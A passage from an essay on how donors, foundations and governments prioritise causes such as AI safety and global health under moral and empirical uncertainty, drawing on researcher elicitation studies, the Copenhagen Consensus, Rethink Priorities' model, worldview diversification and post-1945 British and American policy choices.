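One alternative is to act on the view you find most plausible, but that can mean ignoring a view you think has a 49 percent chance of being true. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed another, the moral parliament, in which each view gets imaginary delegates in proportion to its probability and the delegates bargain. Delegates with 1 percent of the seats can win something but can't take the whole budget.

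People with different values can more easily agree to do some AI safety work than agree on how much to do. Longtermists, most voters and people who care only about those now alive would all like to avoid dying in the next decade. They start to disagree when the work means giving up something else they value.

### Asking researchers for the numbers

If careful people had reliable intuitions about relative value, they could skip most of this theory and state how much better one project is than another. Sempere (2022), in *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, asked six respected researchers in effective altruism to compare 15 pieces of writing, ranging from a comment on a web forum to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. An app showed two pieces at a time and asked how many times as valuable one was as the other. Each researcher spent one or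 two hours on the task.

The researchers ranked the works in fairly similar orders but disagreed enormously about how much more valuable some were than others. One judged the most valuable work to be worth about 130,000 times as much as the least valuable, while another, Gavin Leech, put the ratio at about four trillion. Leech defended gaps of that size in a comment, arguing that a famous book might have 100,000 times as many readers as a short wiki entry, on a subject 1,000 times as important, with 1,000 times as many new ideas. Multiplied together, those factors would make the book 100 billion times as valuable.

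The researchers also contradicted themselves. One rated a work twice as valuable as a second, the second 100 times as valuable as a third, and the third twice as valuable as a fourth. Those ratings imply that the first is worth 400 times as much as the fourth, but when he compared the two directly, he said 33 times.

Some participants weren't sure what "value" meant, and more time would probably have made their answers more consistent. *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons* (Moss, 2022) mentions a later exercise on AI risk that let people give ranges instead of single numbers. Still, the six participants were judging work that already existed, which should be easier than judging what a future grant will achieve. Sempere expected the six to influence several million dollars of grants. The fivefold difference between the two donors' 1 and 5 percent is small compared with the inconsistencies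 he found.

### How organisations rank problems

Organisations that have to spend money can't wait for these disputes to end. They have dealt with them in different ways.

The Danish political scientist Bjørn Lomborg set up the Copenhagen Consensus to rank the world's problems by costs and benefits. In 2004 he asked eight leading economists how governments should spend an extra $50 billion. Specialists wrote papers on ten challenges, including hunger, climate change and civil war, and other specialists criticised the papers. Each economist then ranked the proposals, and the panel took the median of their rankings. It put controlling HIV and AIDS first and three proposals on climate change last.

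The exercise was repeated in 2008 with a partly different panel, a larger budget and new proposals. This time, vitamin A and zinc for children came first and HIV prevention came 19th out of 30. Research on low-carbon energy came 14th, and cutting emissions alone came last. The two lists show that a ranking depends heavily on which proposals people write up and how, but too much had changed between them to measure how consistent the economists were.

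The 2004 panel's treatment of civil war is closer to the case of AI. Its members thought that measures to prevent such wars would rank very high if anyone could be confident that they worked, but left them unranked for lack of evidence. A panel using the same method might well leave AI safety unranked too. That would be honest, but a government reading the list could easily conclude that the problem deserves nothing.

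Rethink Priorities released a computer model in 2023 that compares global health, animal welfare and the reduction of existential risk. Users enter ranges for inputs such as a project's cost, its chances of success and of backfiring, and how long humanity might survive. The model draws random values from those ranges thousands of times and calculates how much healthy life each $1,000 buys. Projects on existential risk have no effect in most runs and a huge effect in a few, so the average depends on rare successes.

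The ranking therefore changes with people's attitude to risk. People who mainly want to avoid the worst outcomes for the world will favour such projects, while those who want to be fairly sure of having made a difference will favour bed nets or, in a related analysis by Laura Duffy, campaigns to free hens from cages. Those campaigns did well under nearly every attitude to risk she tried, though that result requires giving a hen's suffering substantial weight. As Clatterbuck and colleagues noted in 2025, most research has since moved from comparing whole causes to comparing projects within a cause, and AI doesn't fit neatly into any of the old categories.

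Coefficient Giving divides its money among several plausible moral and empirical outlooks rather than trying to put everything on one scale. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who then led it, called this approach worldview diversification. One outlook gives most weight to the long-term future, another to people alive now, and another also counts animals. Staff look for the best grants by each outlook's standards. For several years, for example, a global health grant had to do about 1,000 times as much good per dollar as giving the money to someone who earned $50,000 a year.

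In 2018 Karnofsky expected to recommend that at least half the money go to long-term causes. He gave several reasons not to move all of it there. Each outlook's best opportunities run out as spending grows, and staff who work on many problems learn things that specialists would miss. He also thought people with different outlooks would agree to share the money if none of them knew in advance who would control it.

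This protects the foundation from betting everything on one mistaken philosophy, but the size of each share still depends on a judgement. Moving $100 million from malaria to AI safety requires some view about how the two compare, even if nobody states it.

### Choosing one problem or several

Uncertainty alone isn't a reason to split donations among causes. A donor who thinks a 1 percent and a 5 percent chance of success are equally likely can use the average, 3 percent, which is enough to put AI safety ahead of the health charity. If the donor cares only about the expected number of lives saved, all the money should go to AI safety. The economist Steven Landsburg argued in 1997 that small donors should give to a single charity for a similar reason. A $100 gift doesn't noticeably shrink the problem, so the charity that was the best choice for the first $100 is still the best choice for the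 next.

For a career, a person's own abilities matter more. Suppose an average researcher would do three times as much good in AI safety as in malaria research. Someone who is five times as productive in malaria research as in AI safety should still choose malaria. 80,000 Hours accepts this, and adds that people should spread across more problems as a movement grows, because returns diminish and someone has to explore new areas. In an older list of less-studied problems, which included conflict between great powers and voting reform, it reported that many of its advisers would put 5 to 20 percent of effective altruism's resources into such areas.

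A foundation can be large enough to change how much good the next dollar does. Suppose AI safety work costs $2,440 per life saved when the field spends $1 billion a year, and the cost rises in proportion to total spending, as it does with logarithmic returns. Suppose also that health charities save a life for $5,000 however much they receive. AI safety work would cost the same once the field spends about $2.05 billion. A foundation with $500 million a year should then give it all to AI safety, while one with $3 billion should give about $1.05 billion to AI safety and the rest to health. The larger foundation splits its money even though it has no doubts about the numbers or its values. If the first donor's figure of $12,200 per life is correct, both foundations should give everything to health.

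A government has even less need to decide which problem is most important, because many programmes can pass a cost-benefit test at once. The AI part of Shulman and Thornley's proposal would cost about $1 billion a year, or roughly a seven-thousandth of American federal spending. A legislature can fund that without deciding whether AI matters more than cancer. The ranking matters only when programmes compete for the same money or experts.

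Governments also answer to citizens who disagree. A minister who put the whole budget into the cause with the highest expected value would impose one view of probability and morality on everyone else, and would probably lose the next election. Dividing the budget among several causes wastes some money if that view is right, but limits the damage if it is wrong.

### Why governments did several things at once after 1945

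Post-war governments divided their efforts partly because their problems needed different resources. In January 1947 a small group of British ministers secretly decided to build an atomic bomb. The same government was rationing bread and preparing the National Health Service, which opened in July 1948. The problems also depended on one another, as food and coal did in the Ruhr, so trying to solve only the most important one might have failed.

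They also hedged. On 1 July 1946, just over two weeks after Bernard Baruch offered to put atomic energy under international control, the United States tested an atomic bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. If the negotiations failed, as they did, America would still have a growing arsenal to deter an attack. But the hedge made an agreement less likely. *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, cited the test as evidence that Washington was not serious about disarmament. A government could similarly undermine its own negotiations to limit AI by racing to build the most powerful systems in case the talks collapse.

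When money ran short, governments did have to choose. During a severe winter and a coal shortage in February 1947, Britain gave up three commitments in four days, while it kept working on its health service and an atomic bomb. On 18 February it announced that it would refer the future of Palestine to the United Nations. On 20 February it said it would leave India by June 1948, and the next day it told the United States that it could no longer pay to support Greece and Turkey.
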